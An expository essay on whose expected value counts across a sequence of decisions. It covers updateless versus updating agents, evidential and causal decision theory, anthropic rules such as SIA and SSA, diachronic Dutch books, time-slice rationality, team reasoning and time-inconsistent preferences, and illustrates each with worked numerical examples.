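# Whose future selves to count when maximising expected value over a sequence of decisions

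## The question and the ideas it depends on

Decision theory is the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Its usual rule is to maximise expected value, which means choosing the option with the highest expected value. An option's expected value is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. This rule is clear enough for one person making one choice, but people make many choices, and between one choice and the next they learn things, forget things and sometimes come to want something else. A *time-slice* is a person as they are at one moment, with the beliefs, aims and options they have then. Two time-slices of the same person can work out different expected values for the same option.

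Suppose a friend of Ann's tosses a fair coin on Monday and hides the result. On Tuesday Ann will look at a detector, which identifies the coin correctly 80% of the time, and then decide whether to take a bet that pays her $10 if the coin landed heads and costs her $15 if it landed tails. On Monday she values the bet at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 15 = −$2.50 and would rather not have it. On Tuesday the detector shows "heads". By Bayes' rule, her probability for heads is now (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8, so she values the same bet at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = $5. Should she maximise expected value as she calculated it on Monday or as she calculates it on Tuesday?

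Nearly everyone would side with Ann's Tuesday self, since she knows more by then. Yet in some similar cases, a person who always sides with the later self loses money whatever happens. Philosophers and economists have given several answers to the question of who counts: the present time-slice alone, the person over time, all the selves who decide alike, all the selves who share an aim, or a policy chosen before any information arrives. These answers all agree on Ann's bet, and the reasons they agree show where to look for problem cases.

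### Acts and policies

An *act* is one choice made now. A *policy* is a set of instructions, one for every situation the decider might face. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact game-theoretic definition. An *information set* contains all the points of choice that the decider cannot tell apart from one another, and a policy assigns to each information set a probability distribution over the available actions. Ann has two information sets, one for each reading of the detector, so she has four policies if she does not randomise.

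| Policy | Expected value on Monday |
|---|---|
| Take the bet whatever the reading | −$2.50 |
| Take it only on "heads" | +$2.50 |
| Take it only on "tails" | −$5.00 |
| Never take it | $0 |

These are *ex ante* expected values, which use the probabilities Ann holds before any of the relevant information arrives. *Interim* expected value uses the probabilities she holds when she acts, updated on what she has learned by then. The interim value of the bet is $5 after a "heads" reading and 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 15 = −$10 after a "tails" reading.

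Ann's Monday and Tuesday evaluations no longer conflict. The Monday figure of −$2.50 was the value of betting blind, which Ann does not have to do. If she wrote instructions on Monday for Tuesday, she would write "take it on heads, refuse it on tails", which is what she will want to do on Tuesday anyway. This is *dynamic consistency*, which means that the plan that looks best beforehand is the one each later self is willing to carry out. An *updating* agent acts on interim expected value, and an *updateless* agent follows the policy with the best ex ante expected value. Both would act the same way here, so Ann's behaviour does not show which kind of agent she is.

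Inconsistency can be expensive. A *Dutch book*, as Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, defines it, is a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one although together they guarantee a loss. It is *diachronic* if the bets come at different times. Suppose Ann agrees on Monday that a "heads" reading makes heads 80% likely, but on Tuesday, with that reading in front of her, she will go no higher than 60%. A bookmaker who knows this can offer her three deals:

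- On Monday he sells her, for $8, a ticket that pays $10 if the coin landed heads, with a full refund if the detector reads "tails".
- On Monday he also makes an even bet with her, in which she wins $1 if the detector reads "heads" and loses $1 if it reads "tails".
- On Tuesday, if the detector reads "heads", he buys the ticket back for $6.

Each deal is fair by her own probabilities at the time, but she loses $1 overall whatever the reading is. If it is "heads", she loses $2 on the ticket and wins $1 on the side bet. If it is "tails", she gets her refund and loses the side bet.

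### Evidence and causes

To calculate an expected value one needs the probability of each outcome *given* the act, and there are two ways to read "given". *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) uses ordinary conditional probability. Write P(S | A) for the probability of a state of the world S on the supposition that one does A, and V(A, S) for the value of doing A in that state. Then:

EDT: EV(A) = Σ P(S | A) × V(A, S)

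*Causal decision theory* (CDT) replaces P(S | A) with the probability that S *would* hold if one *were* to do A. Wolfgang Schwarz, in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, marks this with a double stroke:

CDT: EV(A) = Σ P(S // A) × V(A, S)

If the act has no influence on S, P(S // A) equals P(S). So a CDT agent holds fixed what the act cannot cause, while an EDT agent counts whatever the act is evidence for.

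Schwarz's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma brings out the difference. Two prisoners in separate cells each choose whether to confess. If both confess, each gets five years. If both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets eight. You care only about your own sentence, and because your partner thinks much as you do, you are 80% confident that she will choose whatever you choose. For EDT the sums are:

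- Confess: 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 0 = −4
- Stay silent: 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (−8) = −2.4

An EDT agent therefore stays silent. A CDT agent treats the probability q that the partner confesses as fixed. Its expected sentence is 5q years if it confesses and 8q + (1 − q) = 1 + 7q years if it stays silent. Confessing makes the expected sentence 1 + 2q years shorter whatever q is, so the CDT agent confesses. The two prisoners are *correlated selves*, meaning their choices are correlated although neither choice causes the other.

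Causal decision theorists think the EDT agent has confused good news with good results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* says that a good decision "aims for the good and not just signs of the good". Evidentialists reply that an agent who expects to do better by staying silent has sufficient reason to stay silent. Philosophers have argued over this for more than fifty years without settling it.

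### Beliefs about who and when one is

A *self-locating belief* is a belief about who, where or when one is, as opposed to what the world is like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) opens with a story from John Perry, who once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had known from the start that somebody was making a mess, but not that it was him. The entry then gives a purer case from David Lewis, in which two gods know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which god he is.

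The standard Bayesian rule, *conditionalization*, does not work for such beliefs. Under that rule, once a person is certain of something she stays certain. But at half past eleven Ann is certain that it is not noon, and half an hour later she should have changed her mind. Schwarz calls the rule "clearly inadequate" here. He and Chris Meacham arrived at the same replacement, though there are rival ones. Schwarz showed that, under the usual idealisations, an agent is safe from diachronic Dutch books if and only if she follows this replacement.

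A harder problem comes up when one world contains several observers with the same evidence and another contains only one. For a world w, let P(w) be its prior probability, n(w) the number of observers in it who have one's own evidence, and N(w) the number of all observers in it. "Observer" here means an observer at a moment, so someone who wakes twice with the same memories counts twice. The forum essay *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* compares three rules, which come to this:

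- The self-indication assumption (SIA, or *thirding*): weight = P(w) × n(w)
- The self-sampling assumption with a maximal reference class (maximal SSA): weight = P(w) × n(w) / N(w)
- The self-sampling assumption with a minimal reference class (minimal SSA, or *double halving*): weight = P(w) if n(w) is at least 1, and 0 otherwise

To turn the weights into probabilities, divide each by their sum.

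The nicknames come from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads? How likely should she think it is if someone then tells her that it is Monday?

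| Rule | Heads, on waking | Heads, once she knows it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Minimal SSA | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| SSA, counting only Beauty's awakenings | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Maximal SSA, in a world full of other observers | just over 1/3 | just over 1/2 |

Conitzer gives SIA a long-run interpretation, in which a third of all awakenings follow a toss of heads if the experiment is repeated many times. Those who defend a probability of one half for heads argue that Beauty knew all along that she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing about the coin when she wakes.

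The table's lower two rows differ only in whom one counts, and it seems wrong for the probability of a coin toss to depend on that. This is the *reference class problem*, the standard objection to SSA. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) concludes that the problem is less serious for a rule that includes an SSA-style factor, because the choice of class does not affect substantive conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question at hand.

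### Why every answer agrees about Ann's bet

None of these disputes affects Ann's case. Before the reading there are four possibilities: heads with a "heads" reading (probability 0.4), tails with a "heads" reading (0.1), heads with a "tails" reading (0.1) and tails with a "tails" reading (0.4). Once she sees "heads", the worlds with a "heads" reading each contain exactly one observer with her evidence, and the others contain none. SIA multiplies the two remaining probabilities by one, minimal SSA leaves them unchanged, and maximal SSA divides both by the same N, since the coin does not change how many people there are. All three therefore give heads a probability of 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8.

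EDT and CDT also agree. Taking the bet does not affect the coin, and once she has seen the detector, it gives her no further evidence about the coin, so P(heads | bet) and P(heads // bet) are both 0.8.

That leaves the match between Monday's plan and Tuesday's choice, which rests on a simple piece of algebra. Write r for a reading of the detector:

Ex ante value of a policy = Σ P(r) × (interim value, after r, of the act the policy assigns to r)

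Each term in the sum depends only on the instruction for that reading, and P(r) is the same whatever Ann does. So she can find the best policy by choosing the best act for each reading separately, which is what an updating agent does after seeing the reading. For Ann's best policy the sum is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = $2.50, as in the table of policies.

Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, consider an agent who maximises expected utility both before and after a signal, with the same utilities throughout. Suppose two plans differ only in that one prescribes act f after a given signal and the other prescribes act g. The agent is dynamically consistent, in their sense, if she prefers the first plan beforehand exactly when she prefers f to g after seeing the signal. They prove that she meets this condition if and only if she updates by Bayes' rule, and they call the result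 the standard justification for Bayesian updating in economics. Consistency doesn't guarantee good bets, however, because the agent applies the rule to her own view of how the signals arise. If Ann wrongly took the detector to be 95% accurate, she could be consistent and still bet badly.

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) shows a similar result for games with one player. If the player never passes through the same information set twice, CDT and EDT coincide, and so do thirding and double halving. In those games an EDT agent's choice is evidence only about her own choices at the same information set, so the theorem does not cover a like-minded partner in another cell.

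### Four ways for the agreement to fail

The algebra depends on some easily overlooked features of Ann's situation. She is one person with a good memory and steady aims, and no one else's choices are correlated with hers.

**The choice is evidence about outcomes it does not cause.** In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take that box alone, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, analyse a version in which the predictor is right 75% of the time. Before the prediction is made, the policy of taking one box has an expected value of $750,000, and the policy of taking both has an expected value of $251,000.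 An EDT agent takes one box, which matches the better policy. A CDT agent takes both, because the transparent box adds $1,000 whatever the opaque box holds.

The meaning of "beforehand" also has to be specified. Cooper and colleagues point out that if the predictor works from the agent's DNA at birth, a CDT agent who plans at any time after birth still plans to take both boxes. For this reason, they use an evidential notion of the best ex ante policy.

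Whether a choice is evidence also depends on what the agent already knows. Suppose smoking is harmless, but one gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. With the numbers in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, EDT assigns −7 to smoking and −2 to abstaining, so it favours abstaining. This looks absurd, because abstaining protects nobody. Defenders of EDT answer that a smoker can feel the desire. Once she has taken it into account, smoking gives her no further evidence about the gene, and EDT and CDT agree again. This reply seems good for the smoking case, but it is weaker for Newcomb's problem unless the agent can detect in herself whatever the prediction was based on.

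**A person may be unable to tell her selves apart.** A person has *imperfect recall* if a later self lacks information that an earlier self had. She is *absent-minded* if she cannot tell whether she has already faced the same choice, like the driver who does not know whether he has already passed the first exit. One instruction then applies more than once in her life, and the expected-value sum no longer splits into separate terms. Battigalli (1997) highlights an odd feature of such cases in the work of Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. A person may not stick to the plan that was best beforehand, even though her preferences over outcomes never change.

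**Selves have different aims.** This is the more familiar reason a plan fails, and economists trace it to Robert Strotz's work of 1956. Suppose that on Tuesday Ann minds each dollar lost three times as much as she did on Monday. After a "heads" reading she values the bet at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 45 = −1 and refuses it, although Monday's plan was to accept. There is nothing wrong with her probabilities. Her Monday and Tuesday selves want different things, so more information will not resolve their disagreement.

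**A choice matters in situations that did not arise.** In counterfactual mugging, what a person would have received if a coin had landed the other way depends on whether she pays now. The value of one branch therefore depends on what her policy has her do in another, and an agent who considers only the branch she is in ignores part of her policy's effect.

### Whose choices, and whose payoffs

"Whose expected value?" conflates two questions, namely whose choices my choice settles (control) and whose payoffs I add up (concern). The prisoner example shows that the answers can vary independently. The table gives the better act for each combination of answers, assuming that prison sentences are added together.

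| | Add up my years only | Add up both prisoners' years |
|---|---|---|
| **My choice settles only my own act** | Confess (better by 1 to 3 years) | Stay silent (better by 2 to 6 years) |
| **My choice is 80% evidence of my partner's** | Stay silent (−2.4 against −4) | Stay silent (−3.2 against −9.6) |

A selfish EDT agent and an unselfish CDT agent both stay silent, for unrelated reasons. An observer who sees only that the prisoner stays silent cannot tell whether she takes a broad view of what she can influence or of whose years in prison matter. Many arguments in this area start from intuitions about what someone should do, and such an intuition can be right even when the explanation given for it is wrong.

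The candidate answers differ in which choices they evaluate together and which payoffs they count. Counting only the present time-slice means judging a single act by that slice's aims. Counting the person over time also means judging a single act, but by the sum of payoffs across a life. Other answers count all the selves who decide alike, which widens the set of choices, or all the selves who share an aim, which widens the set of payoffs. Choosing a policy before any information arrives includes the most choices, since it covers situations that never come about, and it weights every payoff by the prior probabilities.

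People often answer both questions at once without noticing. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* makes this point about a well-known result, that EDT combined with minimal SSA leads to the best ex ante policy. On the essay's reading, the proof assumes that the people in exactly my epistemic situation are exactly those who act as I do, and that I care about their payoffs as much as my own. But two people might decide alike on different evidence. And someone with identical copies, all sure to choose as she does, might care only about her own payoff, in which case the proof does not apply to her.

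## Time-slices: whether a later self is another agent

The narrowest answer is to judge each choice only by the beliefs and aims of the present time-slice. In *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015), the philosopher Brian Hedden gives this answer a principled basis, at least for beliefs. He holds that, when we evaluate rationality, the relation between two time-slices of one person is not importantly different from the relation between time-slices of two people. So Ann on Tuesday is no more bound to agree with Ann on Monday than with her neighbour.

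The view has two parts. Under *Synchronicity*, a person's past and future attitudes affect what she should think now only through her present state of mind. Under *Impartiality*, she should treat her beliefs about her own opinions at other times the same way she treats her beliefs about other people's opinions.

Hedden uses differences in evidence to explain why most people at first think they owe themselves a consistency they don't owe to others. He imagines a physicist, Fickle Frank, who switches to a new interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day without learning anything, and a conference where the physicists hold a dozen different interpretations between them. Frank looks irrational and the conference does not. But the physicists presumably have different evidence, while Frank's time-slices all have the same evidence. On Hedden's view, the physicists would have to agree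 too if they shared all their evidence.

### Two reasons for the view

One of Hedden's reasons comes from puzzles about personal identity. A woman called Pre steps into a teletransporter in New York. The machine vaporises her body and creates two exact duplicates, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether Pre survives as one of them, as both or as neither. But if Lefty then learns something new, we can work out what she should believe from her evidence alone, without settling that disagreement.

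Hedden's other reason is a moderate *internalism*, the idea that being rational means thinking and acting sensibly given one's own perspective. He takes a person's perspective to consist of their present mental state, so it excludes beliefs the person has forgotten.

Both reasons tell against Conditionalization as a rule about change over time. The rule requires that when a person learns E, her new probability for a hypothesis H equals her old probability for H given E:

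P_new(H) = P_old(H | E)

Conditionalization relates two time-slices of the same person, so whether it constrains Lefty depends on whether she is the same person as Pre. It also goes wrong when people lose evidence. In a case from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, guardians toss a fair coin to decide whether a traveller reaches Shangri La by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by the sea, the guardians replace her memories of the trip with memories of the mountains when she arrives. Suppose she goes by the mountains and is certain of this on the road. Once she arrives, she would have the same memories either way, so her confidence should drop to one half. But she has learned nothing new, so Conditionalization leaves her certain. Ordinary forgetting causes the same problem.

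*Reflection*, a principle due to Bas van Fraassen, concerns the beliefs one expects to have later. Someone who knows that she will give H a probability of n should give it n now:

P_now(H | P_later(H) = n) = n

Internalists can accept the principle, because it only constrains what a person thinks now, given what she now expects. But future selves can be poor guides. A woman who expects to be drunk tonight and to feel sure that she can drive should not conclude that she will be able to. An exception for future selves who will be irrational or will have lost evidence avoids this problem. Hedden accepts the principle with this exception but finds it too narrow, because people should also defer, for the same reason, to a better-informed past self or a weather forecaster.

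Hedden proposes replacing Conditionalization with a rule that applies at one moment at a time. There is a single rational prior P, and a person's probability for H should be P(H | all her present evidence). The two rules give the same results as long as she only gains evidence, because conditioning on E₁ and then on E₂ is the same as conditioning on both at once. They give different results when she loses evidence.

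The assumption of a single rational prior is contentious, because many epistemologists think the same evidence can permit more than one opinion. If they are right, Hedden needs another way to criticise Frank. Hedden suggests that it could be irrational at any given moment to be *disposed* to drop one's opinions for no reason. He admits that this criticism is weaker, because people do not always act on their dispositions.

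### The couple and the bookie

The main argument for Conditionalization is the diachronic Dutch book. Ann was certain to lose $1 because her Tuesday self did not update her Monday self's probabilities by Conditionalization. If that loss shows that she is irrational, then rationality does require her Tuesday probabilities to fit her Monday ones.

David Christensen answered this argument in 1991 with a story about a shopping trip. Easwaran and Stern start from this story in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*. A husband thinks the chance of rain is 25%, and his wife thinks it is 50%. A bookie separately offers each of them a bet that is fair by that person's own probabilities.

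| | Rain | No rain | Expected value for the person betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husband's bet | −$3 | +$1 | 0.25 × (−3) + 0.75 × 1 = $0 |
| Wife's bet | +$2 | −$2 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−2) = $0 |
| Couple's total | −$1 | −$1 | |

In effect, the bookmaker is trading a ticket that pays $4 if it rains. He buys it from the husband for $1 and sells it to the wife for $2. He could do this with any two people whose probabilities differ, yet no one thinks a married couple must agree about the weather. Ann's bookmaker made the same kind of trade with her Monday and Tuesday selves.

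Christensen concludes that diachronic Dutch books prove too much. Combined with Hedden's view, his example yields this argument:

1. If choices by distinct agents together guarantee a loss, the loss does not show that any of them is irrational.
2. For purposes of rational evaluation, a person's earlier and later selves are distinct agents.
3. So if choices by a person's earlier and later selves together guarantee a loss, the loss does not show that any of those selves is irrational.

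Anthony DiGiovanni applies the same reasoning to Sleeping Beauty, whose awakenings can also lose money between them.

Hedden adds that a diachronic Dutch book has the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose Ann's detector reads "heads". Her Tuesday self sells a ticket for $6 that is worth $8 by Monday's probabilities, and her Monday self paid $8 for a ticket that is worth $6 by Tuesday's. If the bookmaker improves each offer by a cent, each self does better by her own probabilities if she accepts, whatever the other does. But both would prefer that neither had accepted. Hedden thinks that a prisoner who confesses is not irrational, and neither are Ann's selves. An evidential decision theorist may disagree about a prisoner whose partner thinks much as she does.

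The argument is only that the lost dollar doesn't prove Ann's Tuesday self is making a mistake. On Hedden's theory she is making one, because her evidence supports 80% and she believes 60%. The couple also come off worse on his theory than on Christensen's view, because if they have exactly the same evidence and there is a single rational prior, 25% and 50% cannot both be ideally rational.

### Can a group be at fault for its losses?

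Darrell Rowbottom, whom Easwaran and Stern quote, does not think the couple are blameless. If a husband and wife share a bank account and can easily talk to each other, but keep making bets like these, it seems strange to call their behaviour rational.

Easwaran and Stern take a position closer to Rowbottom's than to Christensen's. They think a collection of agents is under rational pressure to have coherent beliefs when its members share a goal and can coordinate. While the couple are still in the car park, their different forecasts do not matter. Once they are shopping for the same dinner, he may buy a roast because he expects rain while she buys strawberries and cheese for a picnic. They have then wasted money on two half-planned meals, which a short conversation would have prevented.

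Easwaran and Stern's political example varies the two conditions. Paul and Mitch are congressmen from the same party. Paul thinks the stock market has a 2/3 chance of rising, and Mitch thinks it has a 1/3 chance. Paul takes a gamble that gains the party one point in the polls if the market rises and loses it two if the market falls. Mitch takes the reverse gamble. Each gamble is fair by the gambler's own probabilities, but together they lose the party a point whether the market rises or falls. Easwaran and Stern think that Paul and Mitch should have coordinated. If the second gambler were Nancy, from the opposing party, there would be no shared goal and so no failure. There would also be no failure if the second gambler were Sheldon, a donor who wants Paul's party to win but is legally barred from discussing strategy with him.

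Easwaran and Stern argue that Paul and Mitch can't just agree on a plan and keep their separate probabilities, because the two don't know in advance what choices each of them will face. They need to agree on what ratio of possible gain to possible loss makes a gamble worth taking, and a shared probability gives them that ratio.

The pressure to agree can also arise when no money is involved. The *Brier score* measures inaccuracy as the squared difference between a probability and the truth, counting the truth as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Christensen's couple have a combined score of 0.8125 if it rains and 0.3125 if it doesn't. If they both moved to 37.5%, these would fall to about 0.781 and 0.281, so they would be more accurate in total whatever the weather. That gives them a reason to compromise only if they care about their total accuracy, which two rival scientists might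 not.

Premise 1 therefore looks too strong. A more defensible version would cover only agents who have no common goal or cannot coordinate. This restriction is a serious problem for the argument, because one person's selves usually have a common goal and can coordinate. Ann's selves, for example, share a bank account, and Monday's Ann can leave Tuesday's Ann a note. The argument would still apply to the traveller to Shangri La, who cannot get information past the guardians, and to someone like Saul on the road to Damascus, whose values change so much that he may regard his earlier self as a competitor.

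Hedden can reply that this criticism applies to the pair and not to either member. Each spouse made a reasonable choice when the bookie approached, given what he or she believed. If they should have talked beforehand, the mistake was in some earlier choice, which one can criticise without any special rule for groups. The disagreement is about whether a group can be irrational when none of its members is. Hedden says it can't, while Easwaran and Stern think that shared goals give reasons to be coherent, whoever shares them.

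Fullhart (2023), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, defends premise 1 more generally. A theory is *self-defeating*, in his broad sense, if people can follow it successfully and still achieve its aims less well than they could have. One of his examples, taken from Hedden and originally from Derek Parfit, is a Russian nobleman who is left-wing at 20 and knows he will be right-wing by middle age. At 20 he can sign a binding contract to give $50,000 of a future inheritance to left-wing causes, and at 60 he can give $50,000 to right-wing causes.

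| Outcome | Rank at 20 | Rank at 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Gives to the left only | 1st | 4th |
| Gives to neither | 2nd | 2nd |
| Gives to both | 3rd | 3rd |
| Gives to the right only | 4th | 1st |

If the nobleman follows his current preferences at each age, he gives to both, and the donations cancel out. At both ages he would rather have given nothing. Fullhart points out that most philosophers accept this kind of result for self-interest in the Prisoner's Dilemma but treat it as fatal to theories in other areas. He argues that a self-defeating theory can still be consistent, guide action and provide a standard for criticism. If Fullhart is right, the nobleman's wasted $100,000 does not refute the view that he should act on his present aims, though it does not support that view either.

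### Does a person act as a unit?

Premise 2 faces the objection that people are much more unified than couples. Bratman (2017) describes humans as planning agents, who do almost everything intentional as part of some longer activity they have already partly planned. Unlike a couple, who have to negotiate, Ann can simply decide on Monday what she will do on Tuesday.

Hedden responds that Monday's Ann cannot perform Tuesday's act. A sequence of acts requires the cooperation of later time-slices, so he holds that rational requirements apply to decisions made at particular moments. Most people also care far more about their future selves than a prisoner cares about the person in the next cell. Hedden thinks this concern should show up in their present preferences, and that it doesn't justify an extra rule against losing money over time. Ann's two selves wanted the same thing, and she lost her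 dollar because they disagreed about the odds, not because of a lack of concern.

Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, accepts much of this but thinks that some requirements apply across time. He compares Hedden's reasoning to Zeno's paradox of the arrow. An arrow is not moving at any single instant, but it doesn't follow that it never moves. Similarly, even if a person's present state settles what she should believe at each instant, there may still be requirements on processes that take time, such as reasoning. Someone who disobeys the order "Don't move!", for example, does so over an interval, not at any one instant.

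On Podgorski's account, these requirements govern *processes*, meaning continuous causal patterns of mental states. This helps with the teletransporter, because what matters is how Lefty's mental states are causally connected to Pre's, not whether they are the same person. It also separates good reasoning from luck. Lightning strikes to the head could rearrange someone's probabilities just as Conditionalization requires, but that would not make her a good reasoner.

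Podgorski's reply seems to succeed against the claim that *all* requirements of rationality concern single moments, but it does less to defend the Dutch book argument. Buying a ticket on Monday and selling it on Tuesday is not a single piece of reasoning, so the way Ann moved from 80% to 60% could violate a requirement on processes without that requirement applying to the trade.

The appeal to puzzle cases has another weakness, which Hedden himself explores in *Rationality and Synchronic Identity* (2019). He observes that many requirements depend on who counts as one agent at a single time. It is irrational for one agent to believe both P and not-P, but not for two agents to disagree about P. Sometimes it is unclear whether there is one agent or more. If unclear identity over time were enough to discredit requirements across time, unclear identity at a single time would seem to threaten the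 requirement not to contradict oneself, which hardly anyone wants to give up.

### A hundred gambles, one at a time

Premise 2 can be weakened to the claim that one time-slice cannot choose for another. This version is compatible with Conditionalization and other requirements across time, but it is still enough to produce some surprising results. In 1963 the economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who refused a 50–50 gamble to win $200 or lose $100 but said he would accept a hundred of them. The bundle is attractive because its expected value is $5,000 and the chance of losing money is about 0.04%.

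If the colleague is instead offered the hundred gambles one by one and learns the result of each before the next, we can treat him as a hundred time-slices with the same preferences, each facing one gamble. The last slice has only one gamble left, so it refuses, whatever happened earlier. The 99th slice can predict this, so it sees its own gamble as the last one he could take and also refuses. The same reasoning applies to every earlier slice, so he takes none of the gambles, although he would have preferred to take all hundred.

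The last slice faces a Prisoner's Dilemma, since it prefers to refuse even if all the others accept. But the first slice would accept if it could rely on enough of the later ones to do the same. The colleague would therefore pay to have the gambles bundled together, or to have his option of refusing removed, unless he is a *resolute* chooser, who sticks to a plan even when he comes to prefer something else.

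His selves have the same aims and make no mistakes about the odds. The trouble comes from his attitude to risk, which Samuelson proved to be inconsistent with expected utility theory, assuming that he would refuse a single gamble at any level of wealth he might reach along the way. Someone who maximises expected dollars values each gamble at $50 and accepts all hundred, whether they are offered together or one at a time, so dividing the decision among a hundred selves makes no difference for her.

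### Why changing one's mind looks foolish

Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, uses two imaginary game shows to give a psychological explanation of why it seems so obvious that there are rational requirements across time, even if there are none.

In the first show, box A contains a skiing holiday and box B contains a beach holiday. You put a $50 voucher in one of the boxes and then choose which box to take home. You slightly prefer the beach, so you put the voucher in B. Moments later you decide skiing sounds better, and you take A without the voucher. In the second show, the prizes are a ranch holiday and a cruise, and a die roll has given the ranch a 5/6 chance of being in B. You prefer the ranch, so you put the voucher in B. The ranch turns out to be in A, so you take A, again without the voucher.

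You miss out on $50 in both shows, but only the first choice seems irrational. Doody argues that this is because you could have hidden your mistake in the first show. If you had taken B, the audience would have thought that everything had gone to plan. In the second show, everyone can see that you were unlucky. Doody argues that because humans depend on others wanting to cooperate with them, they have come to want a flattering and plausible story about themselves for its own sake. Someone who could easily protect that story and doesn't is failing to do what she *now* most wants. On this view, the apparent requirement across time is a requirement on a single moment.

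A simpler explanation would be that you abandon your plan in the first show and carry it out in the second. Doody replies that you may never have had a plan. You might have put the voucher in B only because you predicted you would want the beach, which is reasonable as long as you think your preference is at least as likely to last as to change.

Doody also has to explain why people are more forgiving in a case adapted from Sartre. A young man joins the army to fight the Nazis, completes his training and then goes home to look after his mother. He too would have done better to choose differently at the start. Doody points to the high moral stakes, the months between the two decisions, and the way such a choice can change who a person is and whose opinion they care about.

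This would weaken the intuitive case against premise 2, since the feeling that Ann has been foolish would not be good evidence of a rule connecting her selves. But Doody describes the evolutionary part of the story as speculative, and the story has trouble with an agent who cares only about money and pays a nickel to swap a banana for an apple, then another nickel to swap back. She has no self-image to protect, yet she still seems irrational. Doody replies that intuitions about such agents are not fully trustworthy. That may be right, but it is rather convenient, since it discounts an intuition that the story has trouble explaining.

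### The person as a team

In *Team Reasoning, Framing and Self-Control* (2013), Natalie Gold accepts that time-slices make the choices and asks whether they have to reason alone. Her main example is smoking. A time-slice that doesn't smoke gives up the pleasure of a cigarette, while the health benefits go mostly or entirely to later ones. Every slice would like to smoke today and have the others quit tomorrow, so the person never quits.

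*Guard against temptation* (Gold 2021) gives the example of a woman with a packet of biscuits. Before and after tea, she prefers one biscuit to none, and none to two. But once she has eaten one, she prefers two to one. If she can predict this, under standard decision theory she should not start, so she has none, although at every stage she prefers one biscuit to none. She could give away the rest of the packet beforehand or bet a colleague that she will stop at one, but in the standard theory simply intending to stop has no effect.

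Gold's alternative is *team reasoning*, which game theorists developed to explain cooperation between people. A member of a team asks "What should we do?", finds the combination of actions that best serves the team's goal, and then does her part. For one person, the questions become "What should I-over-time do?" and "How should I-now play my part?" Having one biscuit is arguably best for the person over time, so the time-slice that has just eaten it should stop.

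Reasoning as a team with one's later selves is different from caring about them. Gold distinguishes between changing the payoffs an agent counts and changing the agent that does the reasoning, and concern for others changes only the payoffs. Suppose that passing an exam takes three evenings of study. On the first evening, a student who cares equally about all her selves may still decide not to study if she expects to give up later, since that evening's work would be wasted. If she reasons as part of a team, she starts from the best plan for all three evenings.

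Team reasoning can backfire if later selves do not join in. Suppose the woman at tea thinks one biscuit is as much better than none as none is better than two. She should eat the first only if she is more than 50% confident that she will stop there. If she is less confident, the pessimistic advice not to start is better, even by the standards of the person over time.

Gold says that either giving in or resisting can be instrumentally rational, depending on whether the reasoner identifies with the present time-slice or with the person over time. Because instrumental reasoning is only about how an agent can achieve its goals, it can't settle which agent a time-slice should be part of, so Gold looks for a different kind of reason to resist. Couples and political parties can also reason as teams, so her account is compatible with Hedden's claim that other selves are much like other people, and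 she denies only that each self has to decide alone.

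## Planning for a later self who will choose differently

Team reasoning helps only if the later selves join in. Sometimes the present self can foresee that they won't, and must decide how to respond.

Suppose Ann is due a bonus in June. If she spends it at once on a weekend away, she will get 60 units of enjoyment. If she saves it until December, she can afford a longer trip worth 100 units. In January, she can ask her employer to replace the bonus with extra leave in December, worth 70 units. Ann gives full weight to immediate enjoyment and half weight to anything later.

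| Outcome | Value to Ann in January | Value to Ann in June |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the money and saves it | 50 | 50 |
| Takes the extra leave | 35 | 35 |
| Takes the money and spends it | 30 | 60 |

In January she most wants to take the money and save it. By June the weekend away is immediate and counts in full, so she would rather spend the money on that.

*Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz 1955) studies preferences that change in this way merely because time passes. If the weight of an enjoyment depends only on how far off it is, plans are stable only when that weight shrinks by the same percentage with each period of delay. Suppose each month of delay multiplied the weight by a constant d. In January, Ann would give June's enjoyment a weight of d⁵ and December's a weight of d¹¹, so December would count d⁶ times as much as June. In June the weights would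 be 1 and d⁶, so the ratio would be the same. Ann actually gives the two months equal weight in January, but in June she gives June twice the weight of December.

### Three ways to plan

A *myopic* chooser, whom economists also call *naive*, picks the plan that looks best now and assumes that her later self will carry it out. A *sophisticated* chooser uses her later self's preferences to predict what that self will do, then picks the best plan among those she would really follow. A *resolute* chooser also picks the plan that looks best now, but she sticks to it.

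If Ann is myopic, she takes the money, expecting to save it. In June she reconsiders and spends it. By her January standards, that is worth 30, the worst of the three outcomes.

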